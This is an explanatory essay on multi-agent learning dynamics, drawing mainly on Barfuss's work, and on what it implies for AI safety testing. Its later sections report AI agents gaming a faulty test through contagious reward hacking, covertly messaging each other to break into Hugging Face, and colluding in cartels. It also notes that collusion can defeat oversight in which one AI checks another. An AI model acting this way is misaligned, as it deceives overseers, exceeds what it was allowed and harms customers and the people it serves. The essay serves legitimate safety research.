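Insufficient exploration can also produce cooperation that looks learned but rests on outdated estimates. In a one-shot donation game, where defecting is always better for the individual, Geng and colleagues found that learners who start with optimistic estimates can go on cooperating most of the time. Whenever both switch to defection, they soon learn that it yields little and switch back before their estimate of cooperation has fallen much. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, this happens only when the exploration rate is below about 0.29. The temporary cooperation that Goll and colleagues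 observed has a similar cause, and they point out that others could exploit it. Win-stay, lose-shift is more secure because, above the threshold in γ, neither agent gains by abandoning it.

### Seeing less of the environment

Agents can also lack information because they perceive their situation poorly. In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, Barfuss and Mann (2021) extended the learning equations to this case. Each agent sees only an observation of the environment, which may be wrong or may lump several states together, and learns a strategy for each observation.

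The difficulty is that rewards depend on the true state. To average them correctly, the equations need the probability of each state given what the agent observes, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(state | observation) = P(observation | state) × P(state) ÷ P(observation)

P(state) is the share of time the environment spends in that state under everyone's current strategies, so it changes as the agents learn. The formula gives the average that an agent would reach through endless experience with each observation, so the agents don't need to know Bayes' rule.

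Barfuss and Mann applied the equations to three single-agent problems and two games with two agents. In the game most relevant to cooperation, each round is either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, with equal probability, and the agents may mistake one for the other. Without noise, they learn to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and, from most starting points, to cooperate in the Stag Hunt. A little noise makes them worse off, because they sometimes mistake a Stag Hunt for a Prisoner's Dilemma and defect. But above a critical level of noise, cooperating regardless of what they observe becomes stable, and both agents earn more than they would without noise.

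A calculation shows where such a critical level comes from. Suppose defecting against a cooperator gains 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and loses 2 in the Stag Hunt, and the agent's observation is wrong with probability ν. When it observes a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains (1 − ν) × 1 − ν × 2 = 1 − 3ν on average. If ν is above one third, the agent does better by cooperating. Permanent defection remains stable, so the agents learn to cooperate only if they start in the right basin of attraction.

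The benefit disappears if only one agent's observations are noisy. With enough noise, the ill-informed agent learns to cooperate all the time, while the well-informed one defects in every Prisoner's Dilemma and gets a higher reward than it would from mutual cooperation. Each agent therefore has a reason to improve its own observations, although both would be worse off if both did. Barfuss and Mann conclude that shared ignorance is unlikely to arise among competitors by itself, and that an authority might have to control the flow of information unless the environment already hides that information.

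In the other test problems, the effect of seeing less was just as dependent on the details:

- In the penalty game from the 2019 paper, learning stabilised when the agents could no longer tell which of them was the keeper.
- A single agent harvesting a renewable resource usually earned less if it could not distinguish some stock levels, but a few of these coarser views raised its reward by about 1 per cent, and most sped up learning by about 10 per cent.
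- In a task that required moving back and forth between two states, an agent that explored little and received useless signals fell into a cycle with almost the worst possible reward. Once it could remember its own last action, it learned the best strategy within two steps.

The harvesting result is consistent with the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that a rational decision-maker never gains from less accurate information. The theorem is about optimal decisions, and these learners do not always reach the optimum. The successful coarse views made the agent behave as if it were more patient than its γ implied. Barfuss and Mann do not draw a general rule from the five problems, and the gains of 1 per cent are too small to support one.

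*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support. Its Q-learners played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a grid and saw how many of them cooperated. The number of neighbours ranged from one to twelve, and cooperation was highest at about three and declined towards either end. With one neighbour the agents almost always defected, and with many they did not settle on a strategy. However, a larger neighbourhood also means more partners, so the experiment does not separate the effect of information from that of group size.

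### Learning whom to copy

An agent with poor information about its environment can also watch what others do. *Learning Together, Better, Faster* (Barfuss, Tittel and Mann, 2026) examines how quickly agents learn to do this. The environment is in state A or B, and an agent earns 1 if its action matches the state and −1 if it does not. Each agent receives a noisy signal of the state, which can be weak or strong. In the two-agent version, a coin toss decides who acts first, and the second agent sees the first one's choice before choosing. The agents' interests do not conflict, so this is not a social dilemma.

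When both states are equally likely, the agents usually learn to copy when uncertain. The second agent follows its own signal if it is strong, but copies the first agent's choice if its signal is weak and contradicts that choice. At the noise level where copying helps most, a weak signal is right about 56 per cent of the time, the first agent's choice 64 per cent and a strong signal 72 per cent, so the choice is a better guide than a weak signal but a worse one than a strong signal. Copying raises the average reward by up to 14 per cent compared with learning alone. When one state is more likely, the agents learn more selective rules, such as copying only if the second agent's own weak signal points to the less likely state. Copying has no advantage when the signals are so poor that the first agent ignores them, since its choice then carries no information.

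Agents that have a model of their environment learn 10 to 100 times faster than agents that don't. A model-based agent updates each action by its expected reward, even in situations it rarely meets, whereas a model-free agent learns only in proportion to how often it meets a situation and tries the action. Two model-based agents learned about twice as fast together as one did alone, and two model-free agents took about twice as long as one, except near the points where one strategy replaces another. Learning slowed sharply at those points, as it did near the thresholds in the collapse game, but most of the extra time went into gaining the last few per cent of reward. Model-free pairs reached most of a lone learner's final reward in about the same time as the lone learner.

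The twofold speed-up depends on the assumption that watching someone else takes no extra time. Each agent in the two-agent version is rewarded only once every two steps, and Barfuss and colleagues use this assumption to justify doubling the rewards to compensate. At a fixed learning rate, this also doubles the size of each model-based learning step. The speed-up would therefore shrink or disappear if watching took time, as it does when one person has to wait for another to finish a task.

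Barfuss and colleagues suggest that AI systems with explicit models of the world should speed up collective learning, and that purely reactive systems may slow it down. But their model-based agents start with a perfect model of the environment, which real systems would first have to learn. The paper leaves the time this takes to future work.

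## The multi-agent risks report and what learning dynamics imply for AI safety

Barfuss's most direct contribution to AI safety is one section of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues), a report the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. Its 44 authors argue that AI systems that are safe on their own can do harm together. In one experiment, they trained one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, and simulated an ambulance approaching both from behind. American drivers move to the right and Indian drivers to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but the two models blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

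Alignment, in the narrow sense of making an AI system act on the wishes of the person it serves, does not solve this problem. Two aligned agents can still conflict if the people they serve have different interests, and Hammond and colleagues add that even agents with very similar goals can produce disastrous results. They distinguish three failure modes. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, like the two drivers. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in Barfuss's social dilemmas. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should not, for example by keeping prices high.

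Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, which can cause deception and failed bargains.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents or their connections can change the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training and competition can favour undesirable traits, such as aggression.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can set off feedback loops and become unpredictable.
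- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make credible promises miss out on mutual gains, but agents that can may also make credible threats.
- Emergent agency: a group can acquire goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents offer new targets and new methods of attack.

According to the report's note on authorship, Barfuss led the section on destabilising dynamics, Lewis Hammond contributed to every section, and three advisers gave guidance on Barfuss's section. It is therefore unclear from the note who wrote any particular sentence. Authorship also does not imply endorsement of every claim, according to the note. The foundation that published the report has funded Barfuss's work, and his CV lists it among the funders for which he reviews.

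### Destabilising dynamics

The section describes groups of AI agents much as Barfuss's models do. Game theorists usually look for equilibria, but a group of adaptive agents may never reach one, so Hammond and colleagues treat the group as a nonlinear dynamical system. Its variables are the agents' actions and the state of the environment, plus the agents' strategies if they learn. The learning algorithm and its settings then determine how those strategies change.

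A feedback loop arises when the output of a system becomes part of its input. The main example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms made the crash worse by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. Feedback loops also occur without machines, but trading algorithms act much faster than the people who supervise them.

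A single Q-learner will find the best strategy under mild conditions, but several Q-learners learning together may cycle through strategies forever. Even cycles that are harmless in themselves can defeat the purpose of an institution. In a second-price auction, for example, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them. Automated bidders that keep adapting to one another may never settle on those bids.

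In some theoretical models, chaos becomes the norm as the number of agents rises, although Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in the leading AI systems of early 2025. A small change in how much the agents explore can cause a phase transition, which Barfuss's papers call a critical transition. The last problem is distributional shift, in which an agent meets situations unlike those in its training. Other agents cause such shifts whenever they adapt. For instance, an agent that has learned to negotiate against too few styles of opponent may be badly overconfident when the stakes are high.

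The section proposes research on whether chaos in idealised equations carries over to real algorithms, and on ways to make learning more predictable. For safety-critical systems, it suggests that regulators could require pauses or a return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a set limit, much as exchanges halt trading. They could also restrict how often and by how much agents update, whether many update at once, and how many interact. These proposals are still quite general, and the section notes that most of the research behind it uses small, abstract games and simple algorithms.

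### A programme for people, animals and machines

Barfuss and 13 co-authors, including Hammond, set out the wider research programme in *Collective cooperative intelligence*. They want to combine complex systems science with multi-agent reinforcement learning. Complex systems researchers try to understand cooperation before improving it, and use models simple enough to analyse mathematically. But the agents in these models are often too simple, and many just copy whoever is successful. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning try to improve cooperation first. Their agents learn in rich environments where cooperating may take a long sequence of actions, but the simulations are noisy, computationally intensive and hard to interpret. Complex systems science can supply tools for finding thresholds and stable outcomes, and multi-agent learning can supply more realistic agents.

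The programme covers people, animals and machines because learning from reward-prediction errors appears in all three. Researchers could compare the models with behavioural experiments, brain data, or groups that mix people with language models. The paper lists five strands of open research:

- a general theory of which details of a learning algorithm matter for the group
- the conditions for thresholds, hysteresis and several stable outcomes, and possible uses for them
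- the effects of richer cognition, such as curiosity or reasoning about other minds
- cooperation in large groups whose members differ
- the features of changing environments that help or hinder cooperation

In the slides for his talk *Collective Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Sustainability Economics*, Barfuss (2025) writes that "Intelligent technology should also cooperate", but the talk is mainly about why people do not cooperate more for a sustainable future, rather than about AI safety. "Stewardship of global collective behavior" (2021), which he wrote with 16 others, argued that communication technology was changing collective behaviour faster than scientists understood the consequences. It called for the study of collective behaviour to become a "crisis discipline", like conservation or climate science.

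### The argument for testing groups

Barfuss's results suggest an argument about AI safety, although he does not put it in this form. It starts from the finding that small groups of learners can have thresholds, hysteresis and outcomes that depend on the starting point. In the collapse game, for example, identical agents with the same γ either cooperated or defected depending on their history. This finding is well established for the models.

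The next premise is that large systems behave similarly. Barfuss and colleagues call this "highly likely" because the phenomena already appear in the simplified equations, but they describe the conditions as an open research question. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a sharp threshold for two identical agents could blur in a large and varied population, and noise could push a group out of an outcome that is permanent in the equations.

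If large systems do have several stable outcomes, the properties of each agent do not determine what the group will do. Developers who test agents individually can therefore miss a collective failure, because those tests leave out the interaction. Developers who test a group at only one setting can also miss one, because that setting may be on the safe side of a threshold, or the test may start from conditions that lead to the good outcome. This conclusion requires only that some groups in use have thresholds and that testers cannot tell in advance which ones.

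### Do the results apply to language models?

One objection is that Barfuss's agents are very unlike current AI agents. His models contain only a few agents, which face a handful of states and follow a fixed learning rule over many rounds. Most agents built on language models keep the same weights while they work and adapt only to the text in their context. They have no obvious equivalent of γ, so the thresholds from the collapse game can't be used to predict when they will cooperate.

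Other researchers have nevertheless found similar collective behaviour in language models. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told an agent what the rest of its group thought and asked it to choose between two opinions, A and B. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Across nine models and about a hundred pairs of opinions, one formula described most of the choices well:

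probability of choosing A = ½ × {1 + tanh[β × (m + h)]}

Here m is the share of the group that holds A minus the share that holds B. The bias h measures the model's own preference for A, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority (it is unrelated to the β in Barfuss's equations). Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses A with a probability of 0.69, and a group that starts evenly divided moves to A. But if more than about 72 per cent start with B, the formula predicts that the group will settle with about 94 per cent holding B, even though every member prefers A.

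De Marzo and colleagues also found hysteresis. In one run, they added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50. The group switched opinion and did not switch back when they removed those agents. On a different pair of opinions, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. In this study, "misaligned" means only that the group holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split, which need not be harmful. The agents had no task or reward.

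Group size can also matter. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which agents remember their recent rounds and try, in pairs, to choose the same word. They ran most of the simulations with choice probabilities extracted from language models. For one pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred one word, but groups of six or more usually settled on the other. Above a threshold size, the outcome became certain. This threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

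These studies answer part of the objection by showing that groups of language models can have tipping points and basins of attraction without any change in the models' weights. But the agents in these studies conform or coordinate, whereas Barfuss's agents learn from the long-term rewards of a social dilemma. The studies therefore support the conclusion about testing more than they support his equations.

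### Threshold or contagion?

The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the report, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. By August 2026, Anderson, the foundation's research strategist, had three serious incidents to discuss in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In one, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages and together broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent justified continuing by noting that its peers were doing the same. Anderson points out that agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the incident does not show how strongly they influenced one another.

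An experiment can separate the two by controlling what each agent sees. Vaid (2026) did this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a study in which Barfuss was not involved. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass, and forbade them to write code specially for the test. The share of agents that cheated was 7 per cent when they worked alone and 94 per cent among those that saw the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

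Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This difference doesn't prove influence, because neighbours might cheat for a shared reason. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and seeing honest teammates fail also raised cheating. The experiments with controlled records are stronger evidence that agents copy.

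The results look like contagion, with no clear sign of a threshold. Vaid found that cheating by GPT-4.1 rose from 9 to 86 per cent when the record showed one accepted cheat instead of none, and reached only 94 per cent with three. The other two models in this test showed the same pattern. If agents cheated only once enough others did, the largest increase would have come from a later cheat rather than the first. The networks also showed no hysteresis, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

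Contagion can still have a threshold. Cheating spreads if each cheater leads more than one other agent to cheat on average, and dies out if the number is below one. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks at 12 per cent instead of 30, but locating a threshold would require varying the strength of the influence in many small steps, and testing for hysteresis would require reversing those steps. Vaid's study therefore supports the conclusion that tests of single agents can miss collective failure, but not the premise that thresholds and hysteresis are the reason. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

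### Tests, warning signs and incentives

Developers rarely test groups of agents. Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in the documents that companies publish with their models, apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5. But a useful test doesn't always need a large group. Vaid showed single agents a prepared record of what teammates had done, and De Marzo and colleagues used the measured values of β and h to predict fairly well where whole groups would tip. A tester could therefore measure how one agent responds to different numbers of simulated peers, calculate where trouble is likely, and run full groups only there. Those runs should vary the group's size and starting behaviour. They should also change conditions in both directions, because a test that only raises a parameter cannot detect hysteresis.

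A system near a threshold recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and this critical slowing down might give a warning once agents are in use. Barfuss and colleagues suggest borrowing early warning indicators based on it from complex systems science. In the formula for opinions, suppose β is 2 and most agents hold A, but outside pressure creates a bias towards B. As the bias grows from 0.2 to 0.26, the share holding A falls only from 94 to 88 per cent, but the group takes almost three times as long to recover from a disturbance. At about 0.27 the majority for A collapses. Recovery time would thus be a better warning sign than the share itself, but it would give no warning of a sudden shock, such as an accepted cheat that most agents copy at once.

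A designer can also try to change the incentives. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025), which Barfuss co-authored, extends a class of strategies, such as tit-for-tat, that give one player unusual control over the results of a repeated game. In a long Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat keeps the two players' average rewards practically equal, so the opponent can raise its own average only by raising both. McAvoy and colleagues look for strategies with such effects in games with a changing environment. An "enforcer" that uses one makes cooperation the opponent's best course, with the aim of an efficient and fair result. Barfuss's learners had no reason to keep playing tit-for-tat, but a designer could fix the enforcer's strategy in advance. The result covers two agents, so it does not solve the problem of large groups.

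### When cooperation is the harm

Most of Barfuss's models treat cooperation as the good outcome. But when two competing sellers cooperate, they both charge a high price, at their customers' expense. The sellers can face the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as Barfuss's agents, so conditions that help those agents cooperate, such as patience, memory and sometimes noise, could also help sellers collude without any agreement.

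There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two stations, which suggests that the algorithms learned not to undercut each other. Language models can also collude. Anderson reports that Claude formed illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, and that this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed certain business and adversarial training. Collusion could also undermine the many safety measures that use one AI system to check another, since these work only if the two systems do not cooperate against the people in charge.

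The equations are still useful despite this objection, because they show when a joint strategy is stable, whether or not it benefits anyone else. A regulator could use them to look for changes to the learning process that make high prices unstable. But the objection is a reason not to use the models' measures of success as measures of safety. Barfuss and colleagues propose the size of cooperation's basin of attraction as a measure of collective intelligence, but between competing sellers a large basin means that a cartel forms easily. Incentive design has the same weakness, because an enforcer that makes cooperation its opponent's best choice could just as well hold a cartel together, unless the designer also counts the losses of those outside the game.
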